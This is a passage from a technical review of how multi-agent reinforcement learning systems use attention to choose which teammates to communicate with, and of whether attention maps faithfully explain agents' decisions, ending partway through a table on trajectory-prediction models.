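The gated team won 92.7 per cent of battles on 5m vs 6m, compared with 89.6 per cent for the team with the fixed graph, even though the gated agents went without messages most of the time. In the battle that Hu and colleagues illustrate, two of the five soldiers never opened their gates, one kept its gate open throughout, and two switched back and forth.

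The gates did worse on harder maps, where the win rate fell from 96.9 to 83.3 per cent on 6h vs 8z and from 87.5 to 78.1 on 3s5z vs 3s6z. Both results are below the disputed no-communication scores on those maps (93.8 and 79.2). On 1o10b vs 1r, where agents see little, the win rate fell from 96.9 to 84.4. An agent cannot reliably judge from its own observation whether it needs a message, because that observation leaves out dangers that only a teammate can see.

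When Hu and colleagues added a recurrent memory to the gates' input, the win rate dropped from 92.7 to 43.8 per cent on MMM2 and from 83.3 to 46.9 per cent on 6h vs 8z. They suggest that similar past situations in which the agent needed no messages misled the gates. Training difficulties could also explain the drop, since a network with memory could in principle learn to ignore that input.

The training objective does not penalise messages, so it puts no direct pressure on gates to close. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) found that the gates in IC3Net, another gated system, effectively stayed open in fully cooperative tasks. A closed gate in CommFormer therefore does not prove that the message was unnecessary. The gate may have closed by chance early in training, after which the network learned to act without messages.

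### Fixed graphs chosen by chance or by design

Hu and colleagues also trained teams on fixed random graphs, ten for each map, to test whether the choice of links matters. In the published curves, results varied widely between the random graphs, while CommFormer's learned graph did consistently well. They consider the choice especially important on 3s5z, where the team has two kinds of soldiers.

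Some of the variation may come from training itself. MAPPO has no communication graph, yet its win rate on 3s5z has a standard deviation of 26.5 points between runs. CommFormer's runs on the same map all reached 100 per cent, which favours the learned graph. But CommFormer also trained with many different graphs before settling on one, while each random team had the same graph throughout. Training a new team from the start on CommFormer's final graph could separate the two effects. If it did no better than teams with random graphs, the benefit would come from the variety of graphs during training.

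Sometimes the task suggests which links to keep. For the simulated robot HalfCheetah, Shaik and colleagues allowed only physically adjacent joints to exchange information. With several rounds of message passing, the joints earned returns comparable to those of methods with a central critic. Links can't be fixed this way in a battle with moving soldiers, because their neighbours change.

### Random masks as an extra training task

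Iqbal and colleagues used random masks to make training more varied, but kept all the links in the trained team. They give the example of a footballer who has broken through the defence and has only the goalkeeper to beat. This situation is much the same in a five-a-side match as in a full one, so a player who learns to ignore everyone else can apply experience from one to the other.

The REFIL method builds on QMIX, in which each agent estimates the value of each of its own actions and a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate for the team. A higher value for one agent never lowers the team's estimate, so each agent can choose its best action independently. As in UPDeT, REFIL's agents exchange no messages and attend only to the teammates and enemies they can see.

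For each training episode, the program divides all entities at random into two groups. An in-group mask lets an agent read only the visible entities in its own group, and an out-group mask lets it read only those in the other. The network computes every agent's values once under each mask. The mixing network, which has access to the full state, combines the two sets into a second estimate of the team's value. Training minimises

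$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{full}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{masked}},$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the error of the ordinary estimate and $L_{\text{masked}}$ is the error of the second one. Both estimates have to match the same target, and $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. After training, the agents use everything they can see.

Iqbal and colleagues first tested REFIL in a matching game where they knew which teammates were relevant. Eight agents start in six cells, and the program assigns each agent to one of two groups. At every step, each agent moves clockwise, anticlockwise or stays still. The team receives a reward of 2.5 whenever all members of a group are in one cell, loses 2.5 if they separate, and loses 0.1 per step. Each agent can see all the others but can play perfectly while ignoring the other group.

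Masks built from the true groups barely outperformed ordinary attention without the extra loss. Fully random masks did better, and random masks drawn only within the true groups did best. Knowing exactly which teammates mattered therefore helped little by itself. Ordinary attention may already have learned to ignore the other group, since each agent can see who is in it.

Iqbal and colleagues suggest that random masks help because they show the network small situations that recur in many episodes. Two members of the same group may stand in neighbouring cells in any episode, whatever groups the program assigns to the other six agents. If a random mask isolates these two, the network can learn what their position is worth and reuse that knowledge when the assignment changes. A mask built from the true groups always shows the whole group, so it isolates the pair only if the group has no other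 members.

The combination did best for the same reason. REFIL's method of drawing groups isolates a particular pair of agents in about one episode in 126. If the same method divided only a true group of four, it would isolate a particular pair in that group in about one episode in 15. Masking within the true groups therefore wastes fewer draws on irrelevant agents but still varies the information the network receives.

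In StarCraft battles with three to eight soldiers of changing types, REFIL had a higher win rate than every method it was compared with, according to curves over six runs. Replacing attention with mean pooling, which gives every visible entity the same weight, led to poor performance, even though Iqbal and colleagues kept the number of parameters similar. Mean pooling averages over enemies as well as teammates, so this result shows that distinguishing between entities helps in general, but not whether choosing among teammates does.

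The improvement does not depend on attention. A version without attention layers, which replaced the masked entities' features with zeros, did better than QMIX on two of three standard SMAC maps. REFIL took about 24 hours to train for 10 million steps, compared with 16 for the version without the extra loss, so part of its advantage would disappear if both had equal computing time.

Random masks helped only alongside ordinary training. When Iqbal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so that agents trained with random masks alone, the agents learned nothing significant. They still had to choose actions from everything they could see, and the training targets came from the same full view, but the network was never trained with that view as input.

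### Programmed links that replace soft weights

Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, turned attention weights into hard links. They first used 10,000 simulated runs to train a transformer in which every agent receives messages from all the others. They then searched for a short program that selects a few teammates for each agent, favouring programs that changed the transformer's actions as little as possible and kept the busiest agent's number of links low. Finally, they retrained the transformer on 1,000 more runs with the program as a mask.

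A program consists of rules that each pick one teammate. In a task where two groups of agents must cross paths, one program had two rules. The first picked the nearest agent within a certain range of directions, presumably to avoid a collision. The second picked a random agent at least 3.41 units away, which in practice belonged to the other group, so that the groups could coordinate their routes. Unlike CommFormer's graph, these links change as the agents move. The rules depend on the other agents' positions, so every agent in these experiments had a noisy estimate of all of them.

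Choosing teammates at random spreads the work of sending messages. If ten agents follow the same fixed rule, they may all ask the same teammate for a message, and that teammate has to send ten. If each asks one of ten teammates at random, the busiest teammate rarely has to send more than three. Keeping only the teammates with the highest attention weights limits how many messages each agent receives, but one agent may still have to send messages to many others.

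Inala and colleagues compared the methods over 20 random seeds, giving all except the full transformer the same number of incoming links. In two tasks where groups of agents had to fly to their goals without colliding, the programmed links performed about as well as full communication, and their busiest agent had the fewest links of any method. In a third task, where agents had to divide a set of goals among themselves, the programmed links were slightly worse than full communication, about as good as links to the nearest neighbours, and much better than no communication, which gave a loss of 4.13.

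The two flying tasks also offer some direct evidence about attention weights. Agents that received messages from the teammates with the highest weights did better than agents that received them from the nearest teammates. The weights were therefore a better basis than distance for choosing links. In one task, agents linked only to their neighbours could not find out whether they had to avoid other groups, so they always flew a long detour, even when no other group was present. Agents with programmed links took the direct route when it was free.

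Without retraining, the programmed links performed poorly on the flying tasks. The mask changes the weights on the remaining teammates, so the network receives a combination of messages that was rare in training. Some of the drop in performance right after a cut comes from this unfamiliar input, so the drop overstates how much the team needs the missing links. Retraining removes this effect, but the result applies to a team that has learned to manage without those links.

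In another version of one flying task, each link had a 50 per cent chance of failing. The programmed links again matched the full transformer, but the best program needed four rules instead of two. With half the messages lost, four requests bring in two messages on average, the same number as before.

### Links that must exceed a threshold

Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cut links wherever the attention weight is too low. Their system, MCS, trains one network on several tasks at once. For reader $i$ and sender $j$, it computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and multiplies the message by

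$$C_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha_{ij} & \text{if } \alpha_{ij} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that the designer sets. Zhu and colleagues call $C$ a communication mask, but it acts after the network has computed the weights. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and a threshold of 0.5, only the first message gets through, and it keeps its weight of 0.67. A mask applied before the softmax would have raised that weight to 1.

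Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 worked best, while 0.9 tended to lower the win rate. The equation for the weights does not make clear whether the weights of one agent's links sum to 1. If they do, at most one of those links can exceed 0.5, so these thresholds may be stricter than they sound.

Removing the mask slowed learning or lowered the win rate. But this ablation also removes the message weights, so it does not show that cutting links helped. Comparing the full method with a version that keeps the weights but sets the threshold to 0 would isolate the effect of the cuts.

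The benefit of communication depended on the task. In AliceBob, an agent can collect a diamond only while another stands on a button of the same colour. With three agents, MCS won 99 per cent of games, and the best method without communication won 83 per cent. With two agents, that method won 100 per cent and MCS won 98 per cent. On four SMAC maps with identical soldiers, MCS and DT2GS, another method without communication, both won an average of 69 per cent of games. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold to 0.9 for these maps, so few messages can have got through.

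Their comparison also includes the Multi-Agent Transformer, and its scores again conflict with the published ones. On 8m vs 9m it won 9 per cent of battles, compared with 100 per cent in its own paper after the same number of training steps. Zhu and colleagues described the soldiers to the network in a different format, which may account for some of the difference. MCS won 67 per cent on this map, which is higher than the Multi-Agent Transformer's score in this comparison but lower than its published score.

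Xie, Zhou and Ouyang report that their system, ACORN, improves on the Multi-Agent Transformer by an average of 11 per cent on SMACv2. Each agent attends only to the most relevant teammates it can reach, so computation grows with the number of links kept rather than with the square of the team's size. ACORN also changes how the agents coordinate their decisions and how the critic learns, and either change, rather than the choice of links, could have produced the improvement.

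## What attention maps of trained teams show

An attention map is a picture or table of the attention weights in one situation. Most claims that attention makes a team's decisions interpretable are based on such maps. Researchers plot the weights at a few moments, describe what is happening in the game, and note that the high weights fit the description.

Researchers make similar use of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to drive an agent's decision. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that the explanations people draw from these maps are often subjective and impossible to falsify. After testing three kinds of saliency map on Atari games, they recommended using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

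A map of attention over teammates is more trustworthy if its tokens stand for teammates and an agent uses the result to act. Authors should also state how they chose the episode, moment and head. Ideally, they know which teammate matters before they look at the map, as Iqbal and Sha did in Rover-Tower. They also need a comparison, such as the same plot for equal weights, an untrained network or a simple rule like attending to the nearest teammate.

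### Football players near the ball

Shang, Espeholt and colleagues (2021) trained teams for five-a-side football in *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each player's network processes a picture of the whole pitch, and an attention layer with two heads then lets the player read features from its teammates' networks. The published figure shows one head for two players over a few frames. Most of the weight is on players near the ball. In the fifth frame, one player attends to the teammate with the ball and the other to the teammate about to receive it. Replays for all players are available online, which reduces the worry that these examples were hand-picked.

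Nobody had specified beforehand whom a player should attend to. Attention to the passer or the receiver counts as sensible here, and attention to an unmarked striker would too, so it is hard to name a pattern that would have counted against the interpretation. Much of the result is also expected by chance. The goalkeeper follows fixed rules, which leaves four players in the attention layer, including the one attending. If two of them are near the ball, equal weights would put half of the attention on those two.

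The attention weights don't show how a player knows where the ball is, because each player's own observation includes the ball and both teams. The reward curves are better evidence that the attention layer is useful. Against a strong trained opponent, only teams with the layer learned to win, although teams without it scored more against the game's simpler built-in opponent.

### Injured soldiers in StarCraft

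In *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interpret a SMAC battle in more detail. Their system, ACORM, summarises each soldier's behaviour in a vector called its role. They plotted the attention weights of all four heads at three moments of one battle on MMM2, where the team has seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, which heals others. In one head, the highest weights go to the Medivac and to units with low health: a Marauder at step 4, a Marine at step 10 and five Marines at step 36. Hu and colleagues call this an injury-rescue pattern.

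However, the query for these weights comes from the state of the whole battle, and the output goes to a QMIX-style mixing network, which the team uses only in training. No soldier receives information through the weights, so the map cannot show that the Medivac looks for injured soldiers, or that any soldier attends to another.

With four heads and ten units, some meaningful-looking pattern is also likely to appear by chance. Ten units form 45 pairs. If each head ranked the units at random, a particular pair would rank highest in a given head about 2 per cent of the time, and in at least one of four independent heads about 9 per cent of the time. But if an observer would accept any of 20 pairs as meaningful, at least one head would show such a pair about 90 per cent of the time. The match at three moments would be strong evidence if Hu and colleagues had chosen the head and the pattern in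 advance, but they interpreted the heads after plotting them. Their interpretations are also flexible. At step 36, for example, they treat Marines 3 and 5 as low-health units in one head and as attackers in two others, where they describe only Marines 4, 6 and 7 as having low health.

ACORM sorts soldiers into clusters, and in most heads soldiers from the same cluster have similar weights. This follows almost entirely from the mathematics. Training pulls the role vectors within a cluster together, and soldiers with nearly the same vector have nearly the same key, so they get nearly the same score for any query. Hu and colleagues take the similar weights as a sign that the network has learned to attend to roles, but an attention layer with random matrices would also give these soldiers similar weights.

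### A known answer and a small difference

In *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Motokawa and Sugawara (2023) used a task where they knew in advance which teammate should matter. Eight agents collect two kinds of object on a 25 by 25 grid, and each type of agent earns rewards only in certain quarters of the grid. Their system, DA6-X, combines an agent's view of the surrounding 7 by 7 cells with wider information, such as the agent's position on the grid. The attention map shows the weight on each part of the local view, including where a teammate stands.

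In each of four hand-built scenes, an agent sees two objects. In two of the scenes, another agent stands near the closer object. This second agent can collect the object in the upper right quarter of the grid but earns nothing for it in the lower left, so the first agent should treat it as a rival only in the upper right.

| | Upper right | Lower left |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on closer object, other agent absent | 0.177 | 0.229 |
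| Weight on farther object, other agent absent | 0.089 | 0.197 |
| Move, other agent absent | to closer object | to closer object |
| Weight on other agent when present | 0.128 | 0.106 |
| Move, other agent present | to farther object | to closer object |

The agent correctly gives way only where the other agent is a rival. Its local view is the same in both quarters, so its position must have changed both the attention weights and the move. An earlier version of the system, whose attention has no access to position, produces identical maps in the two quarters.

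Motokawa and Sugawara conclude from the higher weight in the upper right that the agent recognises a teammate worth coordinating with. But the weight differs by only 0.022 between opposite moves. In the scenes without the other agent, the weight on the farther object more than doubles from one quarter to the other, yet the move stays the same. The size of a change in weight is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters for behaviour.

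The lower weight on the other agent may not reflect a lower attention score. When the other agent is absent, the two objects together get 0.266 of the weight in the upper right and 0.426 in the lower left, so the share of everything else falls from 0.734 to 0.574, or by 22 per cent. The weight on the other agent falls by 17 per cent. If the objects attract more weight in the lower left whether or not the other agent is present, softmax normalization alone could produce the whole drop.

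Four more scenes used agents that also knew where all the objects were. With two objects at equal distance, the agent gave its teammate a weight of 0.062 and moved away from it. When Motokawa and Sugawara added seven objects out of view on the teammate's side, the weight rose to 0.124 and the agent moved towards the same object as its teammate. They explain this weight as monitoring a competitor, whereas in the earlier scenes they explained a weight of 0.128 as a reason to give way. The two sets of scenes used separately trained networks, so their weights are not directly comparable, but evidently one can't tell from a high weight on a teammate whether the agent will avoid it or compete with it. Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that they did not measure interpretability quantitatively, and that this could be a serious problem in applications such as self-driving cars.

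### A high weight on a teammate without a link

A map can also conflict with the mask. Dolan, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication*, present AsynCoMARL, a system for teams such as satellites that can rarely exchange messages. Two agents have a link only when they are close enough and act at the same time step. A graph transformer, which applies attention along the links of a graph, computes

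$$x'_i = W_1 x_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W_2 x_j ,$$

where $N(i)$ contains only the agents and objects that have a link to agent $i$.

The published map shows agent 0's attention weights at three moments of one episode, in a team of five. At the start, agent 0 has no links to other agents, and its weights on them are all equal. At step 6 it has a link to agent 3, which gets the highest weight. At step 18 it has links to agents 1 and 4, which both get high weights. Agent 2 also gets a fairly large weight at that step, although agent 0 has no link to it.

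Dolan and colleagues attribute this to agent 0 having communicated more often with agent 2 than with agents 3 and 4 during the episode. They conclude that the network learns a trade-off between how close a teammate is and how often it communicates.

Under the formula, agent 2 should have no weight at step 18 because it is not in $N(0)$, however often agents 0 and 2 communicated earlier. The attention layers also receive no record of past communication. Their inputs are the positions, velocities, goals and types of the agents and objects, and the distances along the links. The actor may retain information from earlier messages, but it comes after the attention layers.

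AsynCoMARL has two of these layers, so information from agent 2 could reach agent 0 through agent 1 or 4. It would then arrive as part of that neighbour's contribution and would not appear as a weight on agent 2. A map that multiplied the weights of both layers could show this indirect influence, but it would be unlikely to show exactly equal weights at the start, when agent 0 had no links to teammates.

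A fault in the mask or in the plotting code is more likely. Masking with a large negative number instead of minus infinity would explain the equal weights at the start, when the row had no permitted entries. It would not explain the weight on agent 2 at step 18, when the row had some. The program may also give missing links a score of 0, as G2ANet does. If the two agents with links each scored 1, they would each get a weight of 0.37, and the two without links would each get 0.13. But agents 2 and 3 both lack a link at step 18, so their weights should be equal, whereas Dolan and colleagues single out agent 2. None of these faults alone explains all three moments. Printing the mask and the raw weights of each layer would show what happened.

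### Selected examples and missing comparisons

As is typical, *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on a single example. It presents one plot of allies' positions and attention weights and concludes that the map "reflects meaningful inter-agent correlations".

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2018) selected their examples more carefully in *Modelling the Dynamic Joint Policy of Teammates with Attention Multi-agent DDPG*. They trained routers to divide internet traffic, drew 3,000 situations at random from the stored training data, and plotted 30 that they describe as "non-cherry-picked". However, the attention weights apply to four value estimates inside one router's critic, not to its teammates. They had predicted that each estimate would represent a group of similar actions by the other routers. In the plot, one estimate has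 high weights and steady values, while another has low weights and volatile values. This is compatible with the prediction, but testing it would require comparing the weights with the other routers' actions.

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) avoids the problem of choosing a head by showing all heads and their average at the end of training. Each token stands for one possible action of one agent. The weights are not concentrated on the map's diagonal, where each token attends to itself, and the paper argues from this that the agents do not act independently. But equal weights would also fall mostly off the diagonal. With four agents and two actions each, seven eighths of the weight would be there. In one task, though, the tokens for a particular action attend to the same action of other agents, a preference that equal weights would not produce.

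### What maps are good for

The main advantage of attention maps is that they are easy to produce. The network already computes the weights, so researchers can record them for every agent at every step without retraining or changing anything. In the AsynCoMARL map, for example, an agent seemed to read a teammate it had no link to, which a success rate would not have revealed.

Maps can also suggest design changes. *STAIRS-Former* found the nearly even weights of earlier models by plotting maps of HiSSD, until then the leading method for learning several tasks from recorded battles. The pattern appeared both on 3m, which was used in training, and on 4m, which was not. The paper attributes this to HiSSD's single attention layer and proposes a deeper network. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in Rover-Tower also had a single attention layer and still put most of its weight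 on the right tower. Further experiments could test the cause. HiSSD's maps also show that a method can outperform other methods with nearly equal weights.

Recording attention weights takes little effort, so researchers could test the injury-rescue pattern on a thousand battles instead of three moments. They could use half of the battles to choose a head. In the other half, they could measure how strongly that head's weights rise as a soldier's health falls, then repeat the calculation with the health values shuffled among the soldiers. This would avoid relying on selected examples, keep the choice of head separate from the test, and provide a comparison with chance. It would still show only what the weights correlate with, because a teammate's weight can differ from that teammate's influence on the action.

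### Training attention to carry a meaning

Researchers can train attention to have a particular meaning instead of interpreting it after training. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* with MATE, a method inspired by how people follow each other's gaze. Two agents each apply attention to an image of their surroundings. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous attention map as an extra layer of its own image.

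MATE also ties attention to objects. During training, a detector marks the relevant objects, and the program adds up agent $i$'s attention over each object $e$ to get its share $p_t^i(e)$ at step $t$. Besides the usual training loss, the agents minimise

$$-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{e} q_t^j(e)\,\log p_t^i(e),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $q_t^j$ describes what the partner $j$ focuses on now and later. An object that the partner will next focus on in $\delta$ steps gets $\eta^\delta$, with $\eta$ below 1, and the program scales these numbers to add up to 1. With $\eta = 0.9$, an object in focus now gets 0.55 and one that comes into focus two steps later gets 0.45. The loss therefore encourages each agent to attend to the objects that its partner is about to focus on.

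In the simplest test, two agents must pick the same card out of five. They have seven steps to settle on a card before each makes a private choice. The program shuffles the colours and positions differently for each agent during training, so a habit such as always picking red does not help. The only information each agent receives about its partner is the partner's attention map.

Agents trained together picked the same card in 87 per cent of games, and agents from separate training runs in 82 per cent, against 20 per cent by chance. Without the partner's map, or without the loss that ties attention to objects, success fell to chance. Without the shuffling, agents trained together always succeeded, but agents from separate runs did no better than chance. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues (2021), which rewards agents for having similar attention maps but does not tie them to objects,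 had the same weakness.

These results are stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of an attention plot, because an agent must be able to use the map of a partner it has never met. The published maps add little to that evidence. They show both agents' attention gradually converging on one card, which the loss directly rewards. They also show which object an agent is focusing on rather than which of several teammates it relies on.

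MATE also did best with unfamiliar partners in two harder tasks. In one, two agents must collect apples together, and agents from separate runs scored 0.446 with MATE and 0.229 with ordinary training. In the other, a cooking game, MATE scored 132.2 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 116.8 for shuffling alone. The agents' views overlapped for only about 262 of 400 steps in this game, so they often could not use each other's maps. Benintendi and colleagues note that MATE needs an object detector during training and that they have not tested it with human partners.

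### Interpreting trained teams directly

Researchers disagree about whether to build interpretability into a network or look for it after training. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue for building it in, because explanations produced after training are approximations and can be wrong. In their system, each agent condenses its history into a few vectors called concepts. Attention weights the concepts, and each action's value is a linear function of their weighted sum, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much each concept adds to that value. The meaning of each concept is less clear. Training requires the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation, but this does not make any single concept correspond to something a person would recognise, such as an injured ally.

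In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for interpreting trained networks directly rather than designing networks to be interpretable. They say interpretable designs are often too rigid for complex tasks and large teams. Direct methods don't change the trained network, so they also apply to existing systems that are impractical to redesign.

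Attention maps are among the simplest direct methods, and Poupart and colleagues recommend several more thorough ones. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a fact from a network's internal vectors. Das and colleagues inferred from one episode that the signature of a TarMAC message encodes the colour that the sender is passing over, and a probe could test this. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another situation and measures how the output changes. Relevance methods trace a decision back through the whole network, including the parts that an attention map leaves out.

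The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show that these methods work on cooperative teams. Poupart and colleagues warn that direct methods can produce convincing but false explanations, and that there is usually no correct explanation to compare the results with. They call for standard evaluations, including tests in situations unlike those in training.

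## Tests that remove teammates or change the attention weights

A teammate influences an agent if the agent would act differently without that teammate's information. An attention map cannot show this, because it records only how the network weighted its inputs. To measure influence, an experimenter has to keep a trained network's parameters fixed, change one teammate's weight or information, and see whether the output changes. Equal-weight ablations don't measure this influence, because they train a new network that can adapt to the change.

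### Weight and influence

Suppose an agent reads two teammates, P and Q, with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value is a single number, 0.2 for P and 6 for Q. The agent receives

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 6 = 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78 .$$

Setting P's value to 0 lowers the output by 0.18, and setting Q's value to 0 lowers it by 0.60. Q therefore changes the output more than three times as much as P does, even though P has nine times Q's attention weight.

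*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found tokens with low weights and very long value vectors in trained transformers. It suggests this may help because an input that always matters can stay in the sum through its long value, which frees the weights for inputs that matter only sometimes. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted value instead of the weight alone. In the example, that length is 0.18 for P and 0.60 for Q.

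Masking ranks the two teammates the other way round. Without P, Q gets the full weight and the output jumps from 0.78 to 6. Without Q, the output falls to 0.2. In general, masking teammate $j$ changes the output by

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(x - v_j),$$

where $x$ is the output before masking. Most of the jump comes from Q's larger share and very little from the loss of P's information. If P's value is 0.2 in every situation, P tells the agent nothing, and swapping in P's value from another situation would change nothing at all.

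*Agents that Matter* (2026) also found that, in teams of language models, an agent's measured importance depends on whether the test removes or replaces it. Removal gives high importance to agents whose absence disrupts the system, while replacement measures the value of a different agent in the same role. Reports should therefore state which intervention produced a result.

The agent's own information often bypasses attention. Transformers add each layer's input to its output, and Iqbal and Sha's critic passes the agent's own token directly to the next network. If that token alone puts one action 5 points ahead of the others, and the teammates together can change that lead by at most 0.78, the same action scores highest whatever the attention weights are.

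With several layers, the tokens themselves are mixtures. A method called attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes, accounts for both the mixing and the bypass. It averages each layer's table of weights $A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the bypass, and multiplies the results:

$$\tilde A = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big).$$

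In the chain A–B–C, C's share of A's information after two layers was 1/6. Rollout puts it at 1/24, because A's own token counts for more at each step. But rollout assumes the bypass and the attention output always matter equally, and it leaves out the values, so it would still rank P above Q.

The effects of two heads can also cancel. If both heads put 0.9 on the same teammate, and one adds 1 to an entry of the output while the other subtracts 1, that teammate has no net effect on the entry. Removing one head would then change the output, but removing the teammate from both heads would not. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), early experiments on language models found that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Some heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important,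 while heads for rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A recurrent network encodes every word, and the prediction depends on a weighted sum of these encodings. They argued that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

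Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between the weights and the gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task about newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. For one negative review, which the network scored 0.01, the typical change in score was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was".

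They attribute this to the recurrent network mixing the words before attention weights them, so the vector for "was" can contain much of the information from "waste". When the encoder processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Shuffling did change the prediction in some tasks, such as recognising from a hospital report that a patient has diabetes, where a few words are decisive.

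In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's evidence of weak correlations convincing but objected to their test with altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation can exist without making the first one false.

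They therefore trained a complete rival network to give the same predictions with different weights, minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the rival and $b$ the original. The first term measures how far the predictions differ, the second how far the weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such rivals do exist. On film reviews, one predicted as well as the original with clearly different weights, but the difference was smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

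Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights were useful outside the network that learned them. They trained a simpler network, which processes each word without its context, and gave it fixed weights from different sources. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
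|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The rival's weights did much worse than the original's, except on anaemia, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter in general.

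A further test compared the original network with a version trained with equal weights throughout. On two news tasks, the equal-weight version did almost as well (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Altering the weights is therefore unlikely to change the predictions on these tasks, which makes such tasks poorly suited to settling the question. The same applies to Cooperative Navigation, where Iqbal and Sha's critic did just as well with equal weights.

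Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that training the rival model to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, restricts the search too much. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce rivals with different weights. *There is More to Attention* (2025) cites Bibal and colleagues' view that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) still called the matter contested and noted that most of the evidence came from text classifiers.

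Most participants now distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which identify what the network used. The footballers' attention to players near the ball is plausible, but only an intervention can show whether it is faithful.

Some of the argument changes when the inputs are teammates, because there are far fewer of them. The long film reviews average 179 words, so many sets of weights can give the same sum. With four messages of 32 numbers each, as in TarMAC, only one set of weights gives a particular sum, provided that no message is a weighted sum of the others. Different sums can still lead to the same action. Teammates can also be redundant, as the encoded words were. Two soldiers who see the same enemy send similar information, so moving weight from one to the other changes little.

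### Shapley values and ignored neighbours

Most interventions on models that attend to other agents have been on models that predict movement. Such a model receives the recent movements of a pedestrian or car and its neighbours, and predicts where that pedestrian or car will go next. As with teammates, the network must pick out the few neighbours that matter, although these neighbours do not share a reward.

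Removing one neighbour at a time can be misleading. If two pedestrians block a car's path, removing either one changes nothing, since the other still blocks it, and both seem irrelevant. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, avoid this by testing every combination. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ neighbours, and $v(S)$ the accuracy of the model when it receives only the neighbours in $S$. The Shapley value of neighbour $i$ is

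$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

This is the average improvement when $i$ joins, over all orders in which the neighbours could join. For the two pedestrians, suppose accuracy rises from 0 to 1 as soon as the model receives either of them. Each pedestrian joins first in half of the orders, adding 1, and second in the other half, adding 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The values add up to the total gain from having all the neighbours. A negative value means that the neighbour makes predictions worse. With ten neighbours there are 1,024 combinations to test, so researchers usually sample some orders.

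In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested leading prediction models by cutting the links from neighbours. On pedestrian and driving data, the Shapley value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene, averaged over all scenes, was close to zero. A neighbour copied in from another scene contributed about as much as the real ones. But in basketball, real players contributed much more than players copied in from other scenes.

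Cutting all the links at once led to the same conclusion. The error below is the average distance between the true path and the closest of several predicted paths. The datasets use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model and data | Error with neighbours | Error without |
|---|---|---|
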